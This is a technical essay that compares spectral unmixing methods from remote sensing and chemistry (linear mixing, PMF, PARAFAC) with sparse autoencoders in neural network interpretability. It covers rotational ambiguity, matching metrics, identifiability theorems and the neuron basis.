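# Validating neural network features with methods from spectral unmixing

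## How mixed spectra and neural activations are taken apart

Spectral unmixing methods split the spectrum of a mixture into the spectra of its ingredients and estimate how much of each ingredient the mixture contains. Remote sensing researchers use them to map minerals and crops from aircraft and satellites, and chemists use closely related methods on river water, city air and living cells. Usually the analyst has only the mixtures and no list of their ingredients. An algorithm will return a set of components whether or not they correspond to anything real, and over about three decades both fields have developed ways to check whether they do.

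Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, now face a similar problem. A network turns each input into long vectors of numbers, called activations, and the researchers try to split these vectors into parts that each stand for one concept. As in spectral unmixing, the algorithm doesn't label the parts it produces. Whether the checks used in spectral unmixing also work on these parts depends on how similar the two problems are. No published work appears to compare the problems at length, so most of the correspondences between them are inferences from their equations.

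### One pixel, two materials

A hyperspectral camera records, for every pixel, how much light the ground reflects in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands. A satellite pixel can be about 30 metres across, as Dabier, Kervazo and colleagues (2026), in *nnAEU*, point out, and so it often covers several materials. Suppose that one pixel is 60 percent bare soil and 40 percent tree. If soil reflects 30 percent of the light in some band and leaves reflect 50 percent, the pixel reflects 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38. The same two weights apply in every other band. For all bands at once this gives the linear mixing model:

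$$x = Ea + n, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

Here $x$ is the pixel's spectrum, with one number per band. Each column of $E$ is the spectrum of one pure material, called an endmember. The vector $a$ holds the abundances, the share of each endmember in the pixel, and $n$ is noise. The two constraints are physical, since no material covers a negative area and the shares must add up to the whole pixel.

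The linear model is exact only when each ray of light meets one material on its way to the sensor. Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023) explain in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* that light bouncing from one material to another adds terms that multiply two spectra together, and that the linear approximation fails altogether in finely ground mixtures. They also note that an abundance is a share of area, not mass, and that the choice of endmembers is partly subjective. An analyst can treat a brick as one endmember or as a mixture of clay, sand and concrete, depending on what they want to find.

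If the endmembers are known, only $a$ has to be estimated. Blind unmixing estimates $E$ and $a$ together. A third approach starts from a library of laboratory spectra and selects the few that make up each pixel. Rasti and colleagues use libraries of 240 or 498 spectra in 188 bands in their experiments. Because these libraries have more spectra than bands, many different combinations reproduce the same pixel, so the method needs a criterion that favors combinations of few spectra.

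Sparse unmixing usually uses an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the abundances. If the abundances are non-negative and sum to one, this penalty is the same for every mixture, so it cannot favour sparse ones. According to *MiSiSUn* (2026), most sparse unmixing methods with an L1 penalty therefore drop the sum-to-one constraint. Others keep the constraint and change the penalty. The autoencoder of Dabier and colleagues penalises the sum of the square roots of the abundances, which is 1 for a pure pixel and about 1.41 for an even mixture of two materials, so it favours the pure pixel.

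### The chemists' versions

In chemistry the same decomposition often goes by the name of multivariate curve resolution; Georgiev, Fernández-Galiana and colleagues, in *Hyperspectral unmixing for Raman spectroscopy via physics-constrained autoencoders*, use the two names for one task. A form that matters for pollution studies is positive matrix factorisation (PMF). Norris, Duvall and colleagues (2014), in *EPA Positive Matrix Factorization (PMF) 5.0 Fundamentals and User Guide*, set out the version that the US Environmental Protection Agency distributes:

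$$X = GF + E, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{p} g_{ik} f_{kj} + e_{ij}$$

Each row of $X$ is one sample, such as a day's air, and each column is one chemical species. Each row of $F$ is the chemical profile of one source, such as diesel exhaust, and $G$ gives the contribution of each source to each sample. $E$ now stands for the residual, whereas in remote sensing it stood for the endmembers. Contributions cannot be significantly negative, but they need not sum to one.

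PMF also weights the data. It minimises

$$Q = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left( \frac{e_{ij}}{u_{ij}} \right)^2$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the uncertainty of each measurement. A reading below the detection limit can stay in the data with a large $u_{ij}$, so that it pulls less on the answer. Even so, Norris and colleagues warn that non-negativity alone leaves rotational ambiguity, the existence of many pairs of $G$ and $F$ that fit about equally well.

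PARAFAC, short for parallel factor analysis, applies to data with three directions instead of two. Its commonest use in chemistry is fluorescence. The instrument shines light of one wavelength on a sample, records the glow at a range of other wavelengths, and repeats this for many excitation wavelengths, so that every sample yields a whole matrix. Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013), in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques*, give the model:

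$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{f=1}^{F} a_{if}\, b_{jf}\, c_{kf} + e_{ijk}$$

For component $f$, the number $a_{if}$ is proportional to its concentration in sample $i$, the values $b_{jf}$ trace its emission spectrum, and the values $c_{kf}$ trace how strongly it absorbs at each excitation wavelength. Murphy and colleagues list three assumptions behind this interpretation. The components' signals must add linearly. Each component must have the same emission spectrum at every excitation wavelength, and the same excitation spectrum at every emission wavelength. No two components may have identical spectra or concentrations that covary perfectly across samples.

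### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens and computes one activation vector per token at each layer. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,304 numbers (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, 2026). The working hypothesis is that the network represents each concept by a direction in the space of these vectors, called a feature, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the features present in the input.

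Physics justifies adding spectra, but the case for adding neural activations is empirical. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball summed to approximately its activations for a picture of both. The same was true of photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Over ten further examples, the effect was significant in the activations (p below 0.00001) but not in the raw pixels (p about 0.88). This was a small test on one vision model, mostly of objects side by side, so linear addition is less well supported in networks than in spectral unmixing of a flat field, where optics justifies it.

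There are probably far more concepts than a network has dimensions. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular arrows, but three arrows 120 degrees apart are enough to distinguish three concepts if only one occurs at a time. Features interfere when several are active together, so superposition works only if few are active at once.

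Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on that sparsity to pull the features apart again. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, state the standard form. With $x$ for the activation vector and $z$ for the code, it reads:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, multiplies by a matrix with one row per latent (a latent is one learned unit), and passes the result through a function $\sigma$ that sets negative or small values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its latent's value. Training minimises

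$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

In the older design, $S$ is again the L1 penalty, which can encourage sparsity here because nothing forces the latents to sum to one. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps the $k$ largest values of $z$, setting the others to zero. Many designs add another term to stop latents from becoming permanently inactive. The L0 is the average number of latents active on one input.

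Sparse dictionary learning is older than its use on neural networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes the small irony that researchers introduced it to model biological neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images, whereas interpretability researchers treat artificial neurons as the data and look for sparse factors behind them.

Side by side, the models line up as follows.

| Role | Remote sensing | PMF | PARAFAC | SAE |
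|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | pixel spectrum $x$ | row of $X$ | one sample's matrix of emission by excitation | activation vector $x$ |
| Components | columns of $E$ (endmembers) | rows of $F$ (source profiles) | pairs of spectra $b_f$, $c_f$ | columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ (latent directions) |
| Amounts | abundances $a$ | contributions $G$ | scores $a_{if}$ | latent values $z$ |
| Left over | noise $n$ | residual $E$ | residual $e_{ijk}$ | $x - \hat{x}$ |
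| Fixed offset | none | none | none | $b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Limits on the amounts | non-negative, sum to one | non-negative | often non-negative | usually non-negative, few above zero |

### Where the likeness ends

A spectral scene has far fewer endmembers than bands, while a neural dictionary usually has more latents than the activations have dimensions. The four standard scenes in the experiments of Dabier and colleagues have 3 to 6 endmembers in 156 to 285 bands. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports dictionaries of 4,096 to 65,536 latents, with about 20 or 40 active on an input. A common width, 16,384, gives about seven latents per dimension. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses dictionaries of up to 262,000 latents on the newer Gemma 3 models.

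With three known endmembers and 156 bands, there are 156 equations for three unknown abundances, and ordinary least squares finds them as long as the three spectra are distinct. But when there are seven directions per dimension, infinitely many codes $z$ reproduce the same activation exactly, even if every direction is correct, so a sparsity constraint is needed to select one. Among unmixing methods, the library approach is the most similar, but its spectra are measured in a laboratory, while an SAE has to learn its directions. Rasti and colleagues add that linear unmixing often gets worse as the number of endmembers grows and may fail when there are many, and the scenes they discuss have far fewer components than the smallest SAE.

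An analyst can also collect soil from the field and measure its spectrum alone. Nobody can isolate a feature this way, because a prompt about elephants also contains grammar, a language, a position in the text and much else. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso name the lack of known true features as a key obstacle to improving SAEs. Measured abundances for real scenes are also scarce in remote sensing, but analysts can at least check an endmember against a physical sample.

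Other difficulties are almost the same in both fields. Murphy and colleagues require that no two fluorescing substances vary in perfect step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two network features always occur together, no reconstruction-based objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The brick example also has a counterpart in networks: "golden retriever" is a kind of "dog", which is a kind of "animal", and a dictionary may reasonably contain any of the three.

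### EndNet, a sparse autoencoder for unmixing

Unmixing researchers came to use autoencoders independently. *EndNet* (Ozkan, Kaya and Akar, 2017) trained a sparse autoencoder on hyperspectral images, with the decoder's weights as the endmembers and the hidden values as the abundances. The network has a rectifying activation function and combines two methods that SAE designers later chose between: an L1 penalty and a rule that keeps only the two largest hidden values for each pixel. It then rescales those two values to sum to one. The penalty acts before the rescaling, since it would have no effect on values that already sum to one.

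EndNet differs from a language-model SAE in several ways. It has no offset terms in the encoder or the decoder. In a trial on a scene of Pavia, Ozkan and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder's offset behaved like an extra endmember present in every pixel, which made no physical sense. SAEs usually keep $b_{\text{dec}}$, which by the same argument is an always-active component that counts of latents leave out. EndNet also starts from endmembers found by an older geometric method, and its encoder compares spectra by angle instead of by inner product.

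On the Urban scene, with four materials, EndNet's endmembers were on average 2.5 degrees from the reference spectra, compared with 4.9 degrees for the best competing method. On a simple synthetic scene, vertex component analysis, a geometric method that searches for the purest pixels, was more accurate, coming within 0.1 degrees while EndNet came within 0.6. Ozkan and colleagues ran their remaining comparisons on real scenes, arguing that synthetic data lack the variability that makes the problem hard.

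Sparsity is a weaker constraint in unmixing than in interpretability. Keeping two materials out of four excludes only half of them, while keeping 20 latents out of 16,384 leaves 99.9 percent of the code at zero. The two kinds of autoencoder share an equation, but Georgiev and colleagues define an unmixing autoencoder as one whose code is much smaller than its input, whereas an SAE's code is much larger than its input.

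Both fields also use archetypal analysis, a 1994 method that builds each component as a weighted average of actual data points. Unmixing researchers adopted it for endmembers, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) applies the same restriction to an SAE's dictionary, so no dictionary direction can point away from all of the network's activations.

### Measuring agreement and error

To compare a recovered component $u$ with a reference $v$, both fields start from the cosine similarity:

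$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Chemists call this cosine Tucker's congruence. Remote sensing researchers report the angle $\theta$ itself, called the spectral angle, in degrees or radians. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, 0.95 is about 18, and 0.8 is about 37. Near 1, small differences in cosine correspond to large differences in angle.

An angle of 37 degrees, or a cosine of 0.8, is a very poor match by the standards of unmixing. In the two harder synthetic scenes of Rasti and colleagues, the average angles of eleven methods ran from 0.45 to 9.7 degrees, so even the worst had a cosine near 0.99. But chance produces much higher cosines between spectra than between decoder directions. Reflectance spectra have no negative values, so even two spectra with every band picked at random between 0 and 1 would have a cosine near 0.75, or 41 degrees.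 Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.02 in absolute value, which is close to a right angle. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore barely above chance for two spectra but far above it for two decoder directions. Researchers should recalculate what chance would give before applying a threshold from one field to the other.

The cosine also ignores length. Rasti and colleagues warn against judging an unmixing method by the angle alone, because the angle is zero between two materials whose spectra differ only in overall brightness. This matters less in an SAE, where designers often fix every decoder column at length one and use the latent's value to represent strength.

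When there is more than one component, each recovered component has to be matched to a true one before it can be scored. Nearest-match scoring pairs each recovered component with the true component it most resembles, even if another recovered component already has the same match. One-to-one matching uses each true component only once. Suppose the true directions are A and B, and two latents have cosines of 0.95 and 0.93 with A but only 0.1 and 0.2 with B. Nearest-match scoring pairs both latents with A, for an average of 0.94. One-to-one matching pairs the second latent with B, and the average drops to (0.95 + 0.2) / 2, or about 0.58, because neither latent recovers B.

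Both fields use the Hungarian algorithm, also called the Munkres algorithm, for one-to-one matching. Rasti and colleagues' software uses it to align endmembers, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it to match latents to features. The mean cosine over the matched pairs is the matched cosine score, or MCC, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expand as "mean correlation coefficient". Their formula divides by the size of the smaller set, so an SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are true features could score a perfect 1 while missing three quarters of the features. They also report uniqueness, the number of different features that appear as nearest matches divided by the number of latents, which would be one half in the earlier example.

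For the amounts, unmixing researchers compare estimated abundances with true ones. Dabier and colleagues use the normalised squared error:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum (A - \hat{A})^2}{\sum A^2}$$

An estimate of zero everywhere scores exactly 1, which makes it a useful baseline. On the Urban scene, their own method scored 0.149, while a classical pipeline of simplex fitting and constrained least squares scored 1.293, worse than the all-zero estimate. Rasti and colleagues express the same ratio in decibels, where 20 decibels means that the error is a tenth the size of the signal. This error can't be calculated for a language model, because nobody knows how strongly each true feature was present.

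Explained variance needs no truth at all:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

Explained variance is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect, and anyone can compute it on any data. However, it measures only how well the sum of the components fits the data, and the components can be wrong even when the sum is right. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports explained variance for five kinds of SAE on the small language model GPT-2, along with the MCC between dictionaries from separate training runs. At the smallest dictionary size and an L0 of about 32, a plain SAE with a rectifying activation function explained the least variance, 87 percent, but its dictionaries were the most similar across runs, with an MCC of 0.86. A matching-pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance,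 98 percent, but its dictionaries were the least similar, with an MCC of 0.64.

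## What constraints settle and what they leave undetermined

A dictionary can explain 98 percent of the variance and still come out differently in every training run, because a good fit does not determine the components. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Take any factorisation of the data into amounts $G$ and profiles $F$, and any invertible square matrix $T$ with one row and one column per component. Then

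$$GF = G\,(T\,T^{-1})\,F = (GT)(T^{-1}F)$$

The new amounts $GT$ and the new profiles $T^{-1}F$ reproduce the data exactly as well as the old ones. Chemists call the change from one pair to the other a rotation. *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models* (Paatero, Hopke and colleagues, 2002) explains that the name is traditional. "Linear transformation" would be more accurate, since $T$ need not preserve angles. Only information from outside the fit can narrow the choice of $T$, and in practice it takes the form of constraints.

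### A worked example

Suppose two sources have the profiles $f_1 = (4, 2, 1)$ and $f_2 = (1, 2, 4)$ over three channels, and three samples contain them in the amounts (3, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 3). The instrument records (13, 8, 7), (5, 4, 5) and (7, 8, 13), and the analyst sees only these nine numbers.

Now replace $f_1$ by

$$f_1 - t f_2 = (4 - t,\; 2 - 2t,\; 1 - 4t)$$

The amount of the second source in each sample can rise by $t$ times the amount of the first, to $1 + 3t$, $1 + t$ and $3 + t$, and the fit stays exact with a matching subtraction from one row of $F$. Paatero and colleagues call this change to one column of $G$ and one row of $F$ an elementary rotation.

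If negative numbers were allowed, $t$ could take any value. Non-negativity limits $t$ to between $-1/3$ and $1/4$, and every value in that range fits the data perfectly. At $t = 1/4$ the third channel of the new profile reaches zero, and at $t = -1/3$ the second source disappears from the first sample.

| $t$ | First profile | Amounts of the second source |
|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | (4.33, 2.67, 2.33) | 0, 0.67, 2.67 |
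| 0 (the truth) | (4, 2, 1) | 1, 1, 3 |
| 1/4 | (3.75, 1.50, 0) | 1.75, 1.25, 3.25 |

The two extreme profiles have a cosine similarity of only about 0.90, or an angle of 26 degrees, and the true profile is about 13 degrees from each. Even without noise, the error can therefore exceed 9.7 degrees, the worst method's average error in Rasti and colleagues' harder scenes. The amounts are even less certain, since the second source could be missing from the first sample or present at 1.75 times its true level.

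At the lower extreme, the profile is the first sample divided by three, so the factorisation returns a scaled copy of the sample richest in the first source instead of the source itself. The second profile can vary in the same way, independently of the first. The true profiles are 55 degrees apart, but the angle ranges from 29 to 82 degrees across solutions that fit equally well.

### How zeros close the range

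If a fourth sample contains only the first source, in the amounts (1, 0), its amount of the second source after the rotation is $t$, so $t$ can no longer be negative. If there is also a fourth channel in which the second source gives a signal of 5 and the first gives none, the new first profile has the value $-5t$ there, so $t$ can't be positive either and must be 0. Fixing the second profile as well requires a pure sample of the second source and a channel in which only the first source gives a signal.

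Paatero and colleagues state the general rule that non-negativity makes the solution unique when both $G$ and $F$ contain enough zeros, even if the analyst doesn't know where the zeros are. The shape of the profiles can have a similar effect. If all spectra are bell-shaped peaks of the same width, subtracting any positive multiple of one from another produces negative values somewhere in the tails. Non-negativity rules out such subtractions, which fixes one end of the range of possible solutions even without an exact zero.

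In pollution data the zeros come from unusual days. Paatero, Eberly and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions*, give the example of a snowfall that stops highway traffic. Samples from that day help separate traffic emissions from everything else, but they look like outliers, and an analyst who gives them less weight for that reason loses critical information. Larger data sets tend to leave less rotational ambiguity because they often contain more such days.

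A computed solution can also look more unique than it is. Values near zero appear to block every rotation if the fit has to stay exactly as good. But the 2002 paper by Paatero and colleagues reports that the factors can rotate considerably once a slightly worse fit is allowed, as it must be with noisy data.

### Shares, corners and a third direction

In the example, the sum-to-one constraint fixes the length of each profile but does not narrow the range of directions. Dividing each sample by its total amount turns the amounts into shares of 75 and 25 percent, 50 and 50, and 25 and 75. The first profile can then move only along the straight line through $f_1$ and $f_2$, between (3.25, 2, 1.75) and (5, 2, 0), which have the same two extreme directions as before.

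Many remote sensing methods therefore also assume that every material fills at least one pixel by itself. A method such as vertex component analysis can then pick its endmembers from the data, which removes the ambiguity if the assumption holds. In the example, no sample is more than three quarters pure, so such a method would return the first and third samples, each 13 degrees from the true endmember.

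Minimum-volume methods weaken that assumption. When the abundances sum to one, all pixels lie inside a shape with the endmembers at its corners. This shape is a segment for two endmembers and a triangle for three. The methods fit the smallest such shape that encloses the data. They can find the corners of a triangle even if no pixel lies at a corner, provided that enough pixels lie along the sides, where one material is absent, so they also rely on zero abundances. With two endmembers, the smallest segment ends at the most extreme samples, and the answer is again 13 degrees off.

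Three-way data can settle the matter without any zeros. Suppose that the instrument measures the three samples again at a second excitation wavelength, where the first source glows as before and the second glows twice as strongly. After the rotation, the amounts of the second component are $1 + 3t$, $1 + t$ and $3 + t$ at the first wavelength, and $2 + 3t$, $2 + t$ and $6 + t$ at the second. PARAFAC gives each component a single set of concentrations, so the second set has to be a constant multiple of the first. For the first and third samples this requires

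$$(1 + 3t)(6 + t) = (2 + 3t)(3 + t)$$

which reduces to $19t = 11t$, and so to $t = 0$. If the second wavelength had doubled both sources, any $t$ would have passed.

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal gave a general condition in 1977. For each of the three matrices of a PARAFAC model, find the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. The $F$ components are unique, apart from their order and scale, if

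$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2F + 2$$

In the example, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is just enough for two components. If two components have the same spectrum or vary in exact proportion to each other, one of the three numbers falls to 1. The sum is then at most $2F + 1$, one less than required, which is why Murphy and colleagues rule out such pairs.

Kruskal's condition guarantees that the equations have a unique solution, but that solution has a chemical meaning only if the samples obey the equations. Murphy and colleagues warn that when data depart significantly from the linear law of absorption, the resulting components are neither physically nor chemically meaningful. They add that models of natural water samples almost always contain components that vary closely together, so the condition may formally hold while noise makes the solution poorly determined.

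### Measuring the range and judging the spectra

When constraints leave a range, the analyst can at least calculate it. Paul Gemperline published a method in 1999, and Romà Tauler and co-workers developed it further. As Paatero and colleagues describe it in their 2014 paper, the calculation starts from any one solution $G_0$, $F_0$ and searches, for each component $k$, for the rotation that makes that component's part of the data as large or as small as possible:

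$$\max_T \text{ or } \min_T \; \lVert g_k f_k \rVert \quad \text{where } G = G_0T \ge 0, \quad F = T^{-1}F_0 \ge 0$$

Here $g_k$ is a column of $G$ and $f_k$ is a row of $F$. Gemperline measured size by the sum of all elements. In the worked example, the nine readings add up to 70, and each source truly accounts for half. If the second profile is held fixed, the first source's share can range from 37.5 to 66.7 percent. If both profiles can vary, the range widens to 23 to 77 percent, so an analyst who reported 50 percent from a single solution would be right only by chance.

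The limits depend somewhat on how the analyst measures size and scales the data. Each limit is a complete component from a solution that fits, whereas displacement analysis finds limits for one number at a time. Neither calculation identifies the true solution within the range. Paatero and colleagues wrote in a 2002 paper that, without outside information, there is no basis for calling one rotation the best.

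For fluorescence, physics supplies some of that information. A molecule loses energy between absorbing light and emitting it, so its emission spectrum lies at longer wavelengths than its excitation spectrum. This displacement is the Stokes shift. Murphy and colleagues list what follows for independent organic substances in water:

- The excitation and emission spectra overlap little, usually by less than 50 nanometres.
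- The excitation spectrum may have several peaks, but the emission spectrum has only one.
- If there are several excitation peaks, the substance still absorbs some light between them.
- Neither spectrum changes abruptly over a very short distance.

These rules can expose a bad component in a model that fits well. Murphy and colleagues show a five-component model of their tutorial data that violates each rule. It has an excitation spectrum that runs far into the emission spectrum, several emission peaks, no absorption between two excitation peaks, and sudden jumps.

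SAEs have no direct equivalent of these spectral constraints. The 2,304 coordinates of a decoder direction have no natural order, so they can't meaningfully be called smooth or single-peaked. No conservation law links the inputs that activate a latent to its effect on the output. An analyst can judge whether the inputs and the effect make sense together, but that judgement depends on meaning and leaves more room for interpretation than a rule about wavelengths.

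### Sparsity as the identifying assumption

An SAE lacks most of the constraints that help chemists. Its latents are usually non-negative, but its decoder directions can have negative entries, so it has no equivalent of the exclusive channel. If the profiles in the worked example could go negative, $t$ could grow without limit.

Three-way data would not solve the uniqueness problem either. One could stack the activations of the same tokens from all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B into a three-way array. This requires the strong assumption that each feature keeps its direction from layer to layer and changes only in strength. Even then, with 2,304 dimensions and 26 layers, Kruskal's condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 2,328 components, far fewer than the 16,384 latents of a common dictionary.

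The remaining constraint is sparsity. If a pure sample has the amounts (1, 0), a rotation with positive $t$ changes them to (1, $t$). This makes two components active instead of one, so a criterion that counts active components selects $t = 0$. But the original three samples are all mixtures, and for them the same criterion selects a wrong answer. The true amounts contain six non-zero numbers. Moving the first profile to $t = -1/3$ reduces the count to five, and moving the second to its matching extreme reduces it to four. This sparsest solution treats the first and third samples as the components. Sparsity identifies features only if they occur apart from each other often enough.

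Even then, the pressure on a rare latent can be weak. Suppose latent 1 is active on one input in a thousand. Subtracting a multiple of latent 2's direction from latent 1's leaves the reconstruction unchanged if latent 2's activation increases to compensate on those inputs. This raises the average L0 by at most 0.001, compared with a typical total of 20 or 40. This is an inference from the algebra, and a real encoder would limit the effect to some extent, since a single latent with a single threshold can't exactly compute the sum of two.

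### Theorems about recovery

Several groups have worked out when sparsity is enough to identify features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the minimal set of features that accounts for the data is identifiable, even when the number of features is unknown. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no data point contains more than a fixed number of features and that there are at least as many data points as features.

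*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. This definition doesn't refer to true features, so meeting it doesn't guarantee recovering them. It is still necessary for recovering them, because two conflicting dictionaries can't both be correct.

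Their first theorem is that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Two analysts could therefore agree on every direction in the dictionary and still disagree about which concepts are present in a sentence.

The positive theorem needs four conditions. Reconstruction error has to be low. Each latent has to occur in varied company, so that no two always appear together. The latent values have to vary enough within each combination. Finally, the directions that occur in the data have to be nearly perpendicular in small groups, in the sense that

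$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for a small $\delta$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $z$ is any code that uses only the latents active on two observed inputs. The classical version of this condition covers every possible group of latents, which are far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for groups that occur, so an analyst can estimate it from a trained SAE.

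The theorem guarantees exact agreement only as the error approaches zero, and real SAEs probably do not come close enough. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents left a squared error of 0.166 on unit-norm inputs. Matched dictionary entries from separate runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40 percent (shared latents divided by all latents active in either run).

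When Nelson and colleagues removed the non-negativity constraint on latents, the cosine rose to 0.87 and the overlap to 63 percent, though the error also rose slightly. Their explanation is that a non-negative SAE often needs two opposite directions for what could be one latent with two signs. Non-negativity has the reverse effect in unmixing, where it narrows the range of solutions because real amounts of soil or soot can't be negative. For a network, it is a design choice that may not match how the network stores information.

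Directly encouraging near-perpendicular groups lowered the overlap to 53 percent on Pythia but raised it from 52 to 59 percent on the vision model DINOv2. A more powerful encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both networks, but also the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimisation.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* whether an SAE recovers the true features. They assume a simplified SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The activation is (0.5, 0.2) because the third feature cancels 0.8 of the second. The optimal SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it ranks the first feature highest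 even though the second was twice as strong.

If the true strengths along two opposite directions are 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is exactly the same as for strengths of 0.2 and 0. No method could distinguish the two pairs from the activation alone, and a sparsity criterion picks the second, wrong pair while reconstructing the activation perfectly. In a second example, with three directions 120 degrees apart, true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 are recovered as 0.3, 0 and 0.

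Cui and colleagues prove that the errors vanish in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every input contains at most one feature. Language model activations are less sparse than that, but they are also less crowded than a plane with three arrows. If 40 features of similar strength pointed in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the other 39 would typically disturb the reading of any one by about 13 percent of its strength, which would be tolerable for many purposes. But related features may overlap much more than random ones, and confusing related features is the error that matters most in practice.

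### The shape each autoencoder assumes

These theorems assume that a concept is a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every type of SAE also makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged. A latent with a simple threshold is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK SAE assumes that concepts differ by angle, and that each needs the same number of latents.

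Two experiments tested this on generated clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In the first, which used two dimensions, threshold SAEs perfectly isolated a cluster far from the origin, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 1. For a cluster near the origin, which no flat boundary could separate from the rest, the score never exceeded 0.5. In the second, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster occupied, so no single small $k$ worked for all five.

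Their own design, SpaDE, measures an activation's distance from learned prototypes and forces the latent values to sum to one. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On DINOv2 activations for ten image classes, its latents were also the most specific to single classes. So an SAE can use the sum-to-one constraint, and doing so can improve its results.

The sum-to-one constraint has no physical basis in a network. Materials divide the fixed area of a pixel, whereas an activation has no fixed total to divide among its features. Klindt and colleagues found that the activations for an elephant and a ball add up to the activation for both. The natural code for the joint picture is then the sum of the two codes, which totals two instead of one. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, like the materials in a pure pixel, and note that overlapping concepts may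 behave differently.

Nelson and colleagues scale each activation to length one, which does not require its latent values to sum to one. If the directions are perpendicular, a single active latent has a value of 1, while 20 equally active latents sum to about 4.5. A sum other than one is therefore no sign of an error in an SAE. In unmixing, it may indicate a missing endmember or a fault in the model, which field measurements can check.

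### Neurons as a fixed basis

A network does have one set of components without rotational ambiguity. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks compute

$$W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. One can't insert a general matrix $T$ and its inverse around $\sigma$ without changing the result, because $\sigma(Th)$ differs from $T\sigma(h)$. Essentially, only reordering and sometimes rescaling the neurons leaves the computation intact. By contrast, the residual stream, the running total that each block reads and adds to, has no such preferred axes. Researchers could rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs.

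The neurons are therefore the same for every analyst, but that alone doesn't make them meaningful. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this impression was mostly wrong. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable.

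Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata treats such growth as a single job with offshoots. This is reasonable given the neuron's history, but the result would look like a mixture to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages change depending on how weak activations are treated.

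In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the evangelist John. A list of the inputs that activate it would look incoherent, but its effect is the same each time. The 1 percent finding is narrower than Cammarata's because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

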